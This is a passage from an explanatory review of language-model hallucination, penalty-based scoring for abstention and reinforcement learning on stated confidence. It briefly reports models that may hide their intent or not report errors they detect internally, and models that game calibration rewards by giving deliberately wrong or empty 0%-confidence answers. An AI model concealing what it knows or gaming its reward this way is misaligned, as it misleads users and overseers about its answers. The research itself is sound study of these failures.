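Outside researchers usually can't make this check, because OpenAI doesn't publish the raw reasoning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also warns that future models may skip important steps in their reasoning or learn to hide their intent. So a model may have had some way to tell even if its reasoning never mentions the missing book.

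Anyone can reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* puts a question in a separate category if a model never answers it correctly but expresses uncertainty under at least one wording. This suggests that a confident answer under another wording left out the model's uncertainty. But a model might say "I don't have the text" about any book if the wording invites it. A better test would mix obscure books like *Doctor Fry* with books the model can quote accurately. The examiner would ask what the author says in one session and whether the model has the text in another. If the model sorts the books correctly when asked directly but still makes up the contents of the obscure ones, it has the self-knowledge and isn't reporting it. It probably lacks that self-knowledge if it can't sort them.

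Researchers can also look inside open models. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models arithmetic problems with several steps and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the change. More than 98% of the time, the probe scored a problem with an error higher than one without. But the models' stated confidences fell into two groups with about the same error rate.

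The models' internal activity reflected the error in the problem, which suggests that they detected it without reporting it. But the same probe was almost useless at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, so detecting the error was not the same as recognising that their own answer was unreliable. A probe also learns from examples researchers have labelled, so it may pick up information the model can't use.

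When an image is missing, both explanations may be true in different cases. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that models sometimes answer from clues in the text and sometimes form a false internal picture, in which case they would not detect that the image is missing. The researchers found internal differences between replies that seemed to depend on the image and replies that didn't, but they leave testing whether the two mechanisms cause those differences to later work. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that a model might not notice a missing image because its training data never include examples with a missing image, so it never has to check.

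The answer misleads someone reading about Fry's cricket equally whichever explanation is right, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem. If the model can already detect that it lacks a book, better instructions or rewards may be enough to make it report this. If it can't, it first needs to learn to check, for instance by checking whether its web search found any page of Winterbottom's book or only facts about Fry.

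## Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions

On most exams for language models, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argues that this rewards models for making things up. The researchers propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer beside each question. The model then has to decide whether it is sure enough to answer, but doesn't have to state its confidence as a percentage.

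### Why models guess

The guessing starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it saw them. Kalai and his coauthors prove, for a simplified case, that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This share matters because it is a good estimate of how much the model hasn't seen at all.

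Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know a birthday. But developers use exam scores to choose their data, methods and models, and those scores favour guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model scores best by answering every question, however unsure it is. Massengill and Shuford made the same point about students in 1966.

Suppose two models have learned the same facts, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses will score higher on such an exam. Something similar happened on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer mistakes.

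The researchers also checked ten popular benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts.

### Setting the penalty

Let $t$ be the threshold, the probability of being right above which answering should pay better than abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, a wrong answer has to cost $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is then

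$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.) The old deduction of a third of a mark on four-option exams is the same rule with a threshold of 25%.

Many exams for people penalize wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers had also penalized wrong answers when testing language models, but mostly without stating the penalty in the instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a hidden penalty is unfair to models in the same way it would be to students. A model can't adjust its caution to a penalty that isn't stated, so the model that scores best under one penalty may score badly under another. If the instructions state the penalty,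 a single model can score best under all of them.

The second part of the proposal is to add these instructions to the benchmarks developers already care about. A separate test of hallucination may have little effect if all the better-known tests keep rewarding guesses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), call questions with stated scoring "open rubric" questions. They also give a version that is easier to understand, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns $t$. If abstaining earns 75% of a mark, answering is better only when you are more than 75% sure. Subtracting $t$ from these scores and dividing by $1-t$ gives the penalty version, so the best decision is the same under both.

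AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, already penalises errors. Its index is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{right answers} - \text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions}}$$

so abstaining counts as 0 and the threshold is 50%. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right in April 2026, the highest accuracy of any model up to then. But when it didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. That makes roughly 37% of all its replies wrong, for an index of about 20. A model with 50% right and 20% wrong would have had lower accuracy but an index of 30.

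### Four leading models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule in the instructions would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, at first without mentioning the scoring. The shares below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

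| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third of Claude's. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check, because it lowered every model's share of right answers.

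When the instructions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, however, the researchers told the models never to abstain, so the second step picked the better of two answers instead. That improvement therefore comes from having two attempts rather than from abstaining.

The next table shows how well the models did without the check. A model that always abstained would score 0. The scores at 75% and 90% are those Moon (2026) quotes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

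| Model | Threshold 50%, not stated | 50%, stated | 75%, stated | 90%, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the 50% threshold helped all four models, and they abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90% they still abstained so little that each would have scored higher by answering nothing. A model that answers every question and gets 80% right scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ at the 90% threshold, and one that answers fewer questions must be less accurate on them to lose as much. So at most about 80% of their answers at that threshold were right, although the instructions told them to answer only when they were at least 90% confident.

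### One confidence for every threshold

An examiner has to ask every question four times to see how a model behaves at four thresholds. Asking once for a confidence could replace all four, because the confidence shows at which thresholds the model should answer. A model that is 80% sure should answer at thresholds below 80% and abstain at higher ones.

Suppose the examiner averages the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, using the version that pays $t$ for abstaining. Let $p$ be the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer earns $y$ at thresholds below $p$, and abstaining earns $t$ at the rest, so the average is

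$$\int_0^p y\,dt + \int_p^1 t\,dt = py + \frac{1-p^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{y-(p-y)^2}{2}$$

The last step uses $y^2 = y$. Apart from the constant and the factor of one half, this is the repaired Brier score, which gives a mark for being right and subtracts the squared error. An answer given with 80% confidence gets 0.98 if it is right and 0.18 if it is wrong, while always abstaining gets 0.5.

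Pęski and Stewart's lottery works the same way, with the examiner's random number as the threshold. The student doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, because her confidence determines what she would do at any threshold.

This shortcut assumes that the test taker would give the same answer whatever the penalty, and would answer exactly when the stated confidence is above the threshold. Either assumption can fail for people and models, so the average measures how well a reader would do by applying the thresholds to the stated confidences. The test taker may do better or worse than that when deciding when to answer.

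### BAS and the cost of confident mistakes

Averaging over thresholds also requires deciding how much each one should count. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the penalty version instead, again giving every threshold from 0 to 1 the same weight. Their Behavioral Alignment Score for one answer with confidence $s$ is

$$s \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) \ \text{ if wrong}$$

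This is the rule from the statistics course in Örebro, without the small constant that made blind guessing worth 0.

The two averages differ because the penalty version divides the gain or loss at each threshold by $1-t$. A decision at a threshold of 90% therefore counts ten times as much in BAS as in the other average, and one at 99% counts a hundred times as much. The table compares the two averages for the three test takers from the first section, who each got 60 of 100 answers right. Both columns show the gain over always abstaining.

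| Test taker | Abstaining pays $t$ | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| A, 60% beside everything | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| B, 90% or 15% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| C, 95% beside everything | 0.12 | −0.25 |

C's confidences are better than nothing in the first column but worse than nothing in the second. At a threshold of 90%, C answers every question with 60% accuracy. Abstaining would have scored 0.9 per question, so C loses 0.3 per question. On the penalty scale, the same decisions score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$. The first scale fixes the difference between a right and a wrong answer at 1, while BAS fixes the value of a right answer and lets the penalty for a mistake grow without limit. BAS makes more sense for someone who worries about disasters. Wu and colleagues also allow other weights for people who know which stakes they face.

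Like the Örebro rule, BAS penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, writing 90% instead of 50% lowers the expected score by 0.40, and writing 10% lowers it by 0.11. The expected Brier score gets worse by 0.16 in both cases.

Wu and colleagues calculated BAS for twelve models. On SimpleQA, all twelve scored below zero, so a reader who relied on their stated confidence across the whole range of thresholds would have done better to ignore every answer. The larger models did well on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% right and had a BAS of −5.06. A model with that accuracy would score about the same by writing 99.9% beside every answer. Writing 99% instead would raise its score to about −3.1, because BAS is very sensitive to small differences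 in confidence near 100%.

### Whether models follow the threshold

A model that abstains more under a stated penalty may be reacting only to the mention of abstaining, not following the threshold. Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, designed a study to distinguish the two. He tested three saved versions of each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3): the version trained to imitate example replies, the one trained further on preferences between replies, and the final release.

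The models answered 1,000 trivia questions, with instructions that stated a threshold in the wording of the *Nature* paper. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on these questions. The last two columns are for larger models that he tested separately.

| Stated threshold | Average of the twelve | OLMo 3, final | Tulu 3, final | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
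|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 12% | 2% | 7% | 6% |
| 50% | 24% | 80% | 8% | 19% | 17% |
| 75% | 20% | 70% | 4% | 17% | 16% |
| 90% | 19% | 68% | 3% | 19% | 14% |
| None, with the line | 54% | 58% | 23% | 42% | 18% |
| 50%, with the line | 93% | 97% | 82% | 63% | 38% |
| 75%, with the line | 91% | 97% | 76% | 66% | 40% |
| 90%, with the line | 92% | 98% | 78% | 66% | 41% |

At a 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the instructions called for more abstention at the higher threshold. In eight other open models, some with 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold with the line in place changed abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points.

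Other wording changes mattered more than the threshold. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking for a reply of a few words gave 9%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, without any threshold, gave 55%.

Someone who follows the rule and whose beliefs don't change should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Moon found such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions without the extra line, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. The reversals almost disappear outside OLMo 3 if only replies that openly decline in their first sentence count as abstaining, because the other models' replies usually expressed doubt more vaguely. The AI grader used for the main figures agreed with checked human labels on 97% of a random sample of replies.

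With the "I abstain" line, reversals were rare. A model that abstained 92% of the time at every threshold could still be following the rule if it gave almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, but those estimates would be far too low. Moon took the answers the models gave when told never to abstain and used P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, to estimate which were more likely right than wrong. These made up 46% of the answers on average, and 71% of them were right.

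#### When the examiner supplies the probability

Moon also ran a test in which the models didn't have to estimate their own chance of being correct. He showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%.

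On Moon's measure, a model that applies the rule perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two of the families gave about as much weight to their own estimate as to the probability he supplied, which may partly explain the low average. The average rose to 0.18 when the models were given only the numbers, without a question. Qwen3-14B scored much higher, 0.46 even with its own answers in view, but the table shows that this barely affected when it abstained. A model that can compare two numbers when given both may not do so when it has to estimate one of them itself.

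#### Applying the threshold outside the model

A reader can apply the threshold if the model won't. Moon had each model answer every question, converted its P(True) into a calibrated probability using answers he had already marked, and accepted the answer only if the probability was above the threshold. The table compares this with letting the models decide using the "I abstain" line. The last two columns use the version that awards $t$ for abstaining and show the gain over always abstaining.

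| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Answered, reader decides | Accuracy, model decides | Accuracy, reader decides | Gain, model decides | Gain, reader decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At 50%, the reader does much better by accepting more answers. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy between the few answers the models gave and an equal number with the highest P(True), so the models weren't clearly worse at choosing which questions to answer. At 75%, the difference in gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

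The calibration also has to suit the questions. Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the reader accepted 29% of the answers and did worse than by accepting none. Probabilities calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA were too cautious, which did less harm.

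#### Larger models

Moon's study doesn't include the leading commercial models, and the four in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. According to Moon, so did the large models that Kumaran and colleagues (2026) tested in *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted abstention, and showed in one model that it was a cause. But the models still departed from the rule. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, which would be right only if its confidence in its best answer was below 10% on nearly half of the questions.

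Large models may therefore have a usable sense of confidence but apply the wrong cutoff when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which Moon also discusses, found that models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty grew, and that applying the threshold set by the penalty to their stated confidence afterwards gave better results.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

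Moon then tried to teach the final version of OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using 2,276 trivia questions. He again used P(True) to estimate the chance that each of the model's answers was right, and trained the model to answer only if this chance was above the stated threshold. The thresholds were 50% and 90%, but some questions had no stated threshold and others came with an instruction never to abstain.

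The share of questions the model answered should fall steadily as the threshold rises. Instead, the model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 31% at 50%, 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and none at 90%. It had roughly learned what to do at 50% but answered far too few questions at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training.

The model's caution also depended on the exact wording. When Moon put a request for a few-word reply before the question, the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 90%. When he stated the scoring as point penalties, the model answered 32% to 42% of questions, and higher penalties did not make it more cautious.

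Training with four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it almost never declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. It also scored better than always abstaining would at 40% and 60%, which it hadn't seen in training. But at unseen thresholds, its choices of which questions to answer didn't match the training rule closely enough to pass a test Moon had set in advance. Asking for a short reply still made it answer 93% of questions at 75%. This version also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

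He checked whether the model had learned about its own knowledge or only about which questions are hard. He trained another copy of OLMo 3 on a different model's right and wrong answers. The copy trained on OLMo 3's answers was no better than this one at choosing which questions to answer. It seems to have learned which questions are difficult for models in general, which is useful but isn't self-knowledge in the sense used here.

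Training the model to state an accurate confidence went worse. In two of three attempts, OLMo 3 ended up giving a confidence of 29% for about 99% of its answers. As with A's 60%, a reader can't use this number to decide which answers to trust.

The results on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, were more encouraging. Its score at the 75% threshold, which it hadn't seen in training, rose from −0.054 to 0.088, and training on its own answers worked slightly better than training on another model's. After confidence training, it used 14 different percentages, and a reader who accepted only answers with stated confidence above 75% would have scored 0.074. These figures come from a single training run and 500 questions, but they suggest that the failure on OLMo 3 isn't a general limit of training.

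For OLMo 3, applying the threshold outside the model still worked best. It scored 0.112 at 50% and 0.036 at 75%, but at 90% it did slightly worse than always abstaining. At 75%, it did worse than always abstaining when Moon calibrated it on 100 marked answers and better when he used 200.

### Objections to penalties

OpenAI's post about *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that greater accuracy won't eliminate hallucinations, despite what some people expect, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so accuracy will never reach 100%. The post also disputes the view that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain.

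Exams can test this directly with unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) does so and reports that reasoning models fail on them. Moon tested answerable questions, where a model can't get a good score just by recognising a suspicious type of question. A model needs to recognise unanswerable questions and also to judge when it is likely to get an answerable one wrong. Results on the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench already showed that a model can do the first without the second.

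Another objection is that no single penalty is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's weight limit, and they don't claim that a penalty of 3 is correct for any particular use. They answer that a stated penalty is at least clear, even if the examiner picks it at random, and that testing several penalties shows whether a model can adjust.

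High penalties can also make a useless model look good. At the 90% threshold, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten all four leading models on SimpleQA. That ranking is fair if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, because a user would then be better off without those models' answers. But it would be very misleading as a ranking of what the models know, so an examiner should also report the score with no penalty, where the program gets 0.

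Moon's results most strengthen the objection that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept that exams without stated scoring are closer to normal use, but they hope that a model that learns to weigh the stakes on exams will be more reliable elsewhere. However, Moon's trained model became reckless when asked to keep its reply short, which is a common request. A developer who wants a cautious model would have to test its decisions under the kinds of wording that users choose, many of which don't mention mistakes.

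Abstaining is a crude way to express doubt. A model that can narrow someone's birthday to autumn but not to a day must either guess a date or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges this, but notes that numerical confidence can sound absurd in conversation, such as 1/365 certainty about a birthday. That is a reason to leave the number out of the reply a user sees, but an examiner, or a program that decides which answers to pass on, can still collect it separately.

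## Training a language model on correctness and confidence together

A developer who wants better stated confidences can include them in a model's training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and a program rewards the better ones. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from this reward, which gives the repaired score described in the section on the Örebro exam. Unlike Moon's threshold training, which taught a model when to answer, this method has the model answer every question and state how sure it is.

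### One training step

The prompt tells the model to reason, give an answer, analyse what might be wrong with it, and write a confidence between 0 and 1. The model writes 32 replies to the same question. A program compares each answer with the official one, calculates each reply's reward, and subtracts the group's average. Training then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average replies less likely. The table shows how this would work with only four replies.

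| Reply | Reward for correctness only | Compared with average | Reward with the Brier term | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | 1 | +0.50 | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| Right, 50% | 1 | +0.50 | 0.75 | +0.54 |
| Wrong, 30% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, 90% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −1.02 |

The usual reward gives the same score to the confident wrong answer and the hesitant one. With the Brier term added, training discourages the confident one more than three times as strongly.

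One test question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model trained on correctness alone named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier term named a David W. Schiedek, added that he isn't well known in oceanography, and gave 25% confidence. Both were wrong, since the winner was Annick Bricaud, but the second model's low confidence gave readers a reason to doubt its answer.

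### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one run they trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts needed for a confident answer. In another run they used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

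They compared the result with the same model trained on correctness alone. They also got confidences from that model in two other ways. One used a classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict which answers were right. The other used the average probability the model gave to the text of its answer. Discrimination in the table is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The new subjects were six other sets of questions for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on maths.

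| Training | Share right | Discrimination | Calibration error | Share right, new subjects | Discrimination, new subjects | Calibration error, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
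| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, if at all. It was 0.9 points lower on HotpotQA, where the margin of error is about 3 points, and 0.2 points lower on maths. On new subjects, it was 2.3 points higher after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on maths. The abstract of the 2026 conference version claims "no loss in accuracy", which is fair for the main method but not for a variant in which the model first imitated 500 examples with analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised discrimination on maths to 0.78, but accuracy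 on new subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

The gains in discrimination are less impressive than the gains in calibration. On maths, the classifier was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the probability of the answer text did at least as well as the trained confidence, and rescaling could fix that probability's poor calibration. The advantage of training on confidence was clearest on new subjects.

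Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its doubts. For the model trained on correctness alone, adding this analysis lowered calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Rewarding calibration alone does not work. When Damani and colleagues continued training with only the Brier score as the reward, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier score without a single correct answer.

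Adding a mark for correctness removes the incentive to give knowingly wrong answers only if the mark is large enough for the scoring rule. Suppose the developer keeps the mark at 1 but replaces the Brier term with the logarithmic score, so that a right answer at confidence $p$ earns $1+\ln p$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-p)$. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns an expected $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$, while a knowingly wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

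| Chance of being right, honestly stated | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, doubled Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

No fixed mark for correctness makes the logarithmic score safe for every answer. If the mark is $\lambda$ and the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward for honesty is

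$$\lambda q + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q), \qquad \text{with slope} \qquad \lambda - \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

As $q$ approaches zero, the last term grows without limit, so the slope is always negative for sufficiently unlikely answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the expected reward falls as $q$ rises to 27%, so below that point a slightly better guess earns less than a worse one. With $\lambda = 5.3$, this happens only below about 0.5%, which hardly matters in practice. Bickel's students don't have this problem because they divide their probability among all the options instead of choosing one, so they can't choose a wrong answer on purpose.

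Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or write −1 with 0% confidence. It learned to write −1 almost every time, which gave it 0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0. With the Brier term, it got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version got 59.5% right and showed no sign of answering wrongly on purpose.

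In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find this behaviour on realistic questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy questions right | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
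| With the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, where the model had the most to gain by giving up. Some replies said "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both the doubled Brier term and the logarithmic score drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, but neither did much harm on the original HotpotQA. A developer who tried the logarithmic score on only one set of questions could easily miss the problem.

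Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging a stated penalty over thresholds, as BAS does, never rewards deliberate mistakes, whatever weight each threshold gets. But a rule with this property can still train a model poorly. With the BAS rule, their model got only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 53% after training on correctness alone.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Researchers disagree about whether the Brier term reduces accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report a noticeable loss on problems from the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition. They blame a conflict between the two goals. A model tends to write higher confidences in correct replies, so making those replies more common also raises its average confidence, when an overconfident model's confidence should fall. But their formula doesn't count the rise in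 accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. They propose rewarding the answer only for correctness and the confidence only for calibration, and report accuracy 4.3% higher than with Damani's method across five sets of maths problems.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, reran both methods on Qwen3-8B and found no such loss. On eight sets of maths problems, the model got 64.2% right after training on correctness alone, 65.3% with Damani's method and 64.7% with Ma's. These differences are small, and the two groups used different training settings and problems, so the Brier term may lower accuracy in some settings but not others.

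Wang and colleagues found a different weakness: a model can learn only from the confidences it writes. Before training, the three models they examined wrote a number below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. If a model writes 20% once in a thousand replies, a group of 32 replies has only about a 3% chance of including it, so the model rarely learns that 20% would have earned a higher reward. When they reran Damani's method, calibration error fell during training, but discrimination didn't rise and the confidences stayed on a few high values. In their final tests, though, discrimination on maths was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

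To fix this, they teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and they give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and its own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. Adding this stage to Damani's method reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. Discrimination rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on maths but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects.

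Other follow-ups change the reward. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) gives the model a bonus when it is right with confidence above a cutoff or wrong with confidence at or below it, and a penalty otherwise. It adds other rewards to stop the model giving wrong answers on purpose. The bonus doesn't depend on how far the confidence is from the cutoff, so it can't teach a model to distinguish 60% from 95%. When Wang and colleagues tested this method, calibration on subjects other than maths was about as bad as before training. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier term and also uses confidence expressed during the reasoning.

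Forecasting may need a different method. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that when a model's answer is itself a probability for a future event, training on a proper scoring rule makes the model's calibration worse in practice.

### What the exam measures after training

Once a model has trained on the scoring rule, a good score may show only that it has learned how often it is right on each type of question. Suppose an exam has 100 sums, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 obscure facts, of which it gets 10 right. It writes 90% beside every sum and 10% beside every fact. It is perfectly calibrated, and its discrimination over the whole exam is 0.90. But within each type its discrimination is 0.50, which is no better than chance, so its confidences don't help a reader find the ten wrong sums.

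These averages can still be useful to someone who doesn't know how good the model is at each subject. But a reader could also learn them by marking a sample of each type of question, and the averages may stop being accurate when the questions change. They can also mislead an examiner who looks only at calibration. Wang and colleagues' preparatory stage, used alone, reduced calibration error on subjects other than maths from 0.47 to 0.25, which would have suggested that the model had become better at judging its answers, but discrimination fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

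Damani's model learned more than one average per subject. After training on HotpotQA, its discrimination within each of the six new sets ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 after training on correctness alone. The lowest figure, on graduate-level science questions, is barely distinguishable from chance. Each set also contains several types of question, and differences between types can raise discrimination. On HotpotQA, discrimination was 0.80 when some questions lacked the necessary paragraphs and 0.69 when none did. Part of the 0.80 probably comes from noticing missing paragraphs, which is useful but doesn't help the model find mistakes when none are missing.

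#### New subjects and changed difficulty

New subjects are a good test because the averages a model learned in training may be wrong there. The test should include both easy and hard subjects. Damani's model got 12% right on SimpleQA and 91% on CommonsenseQA, a set of easy questions about everyday life. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its calibration errors put its average confidence at about 46% and 61%. Its accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA but its confidence was only about 15 points higher, so the hard-easy effect remained after training.

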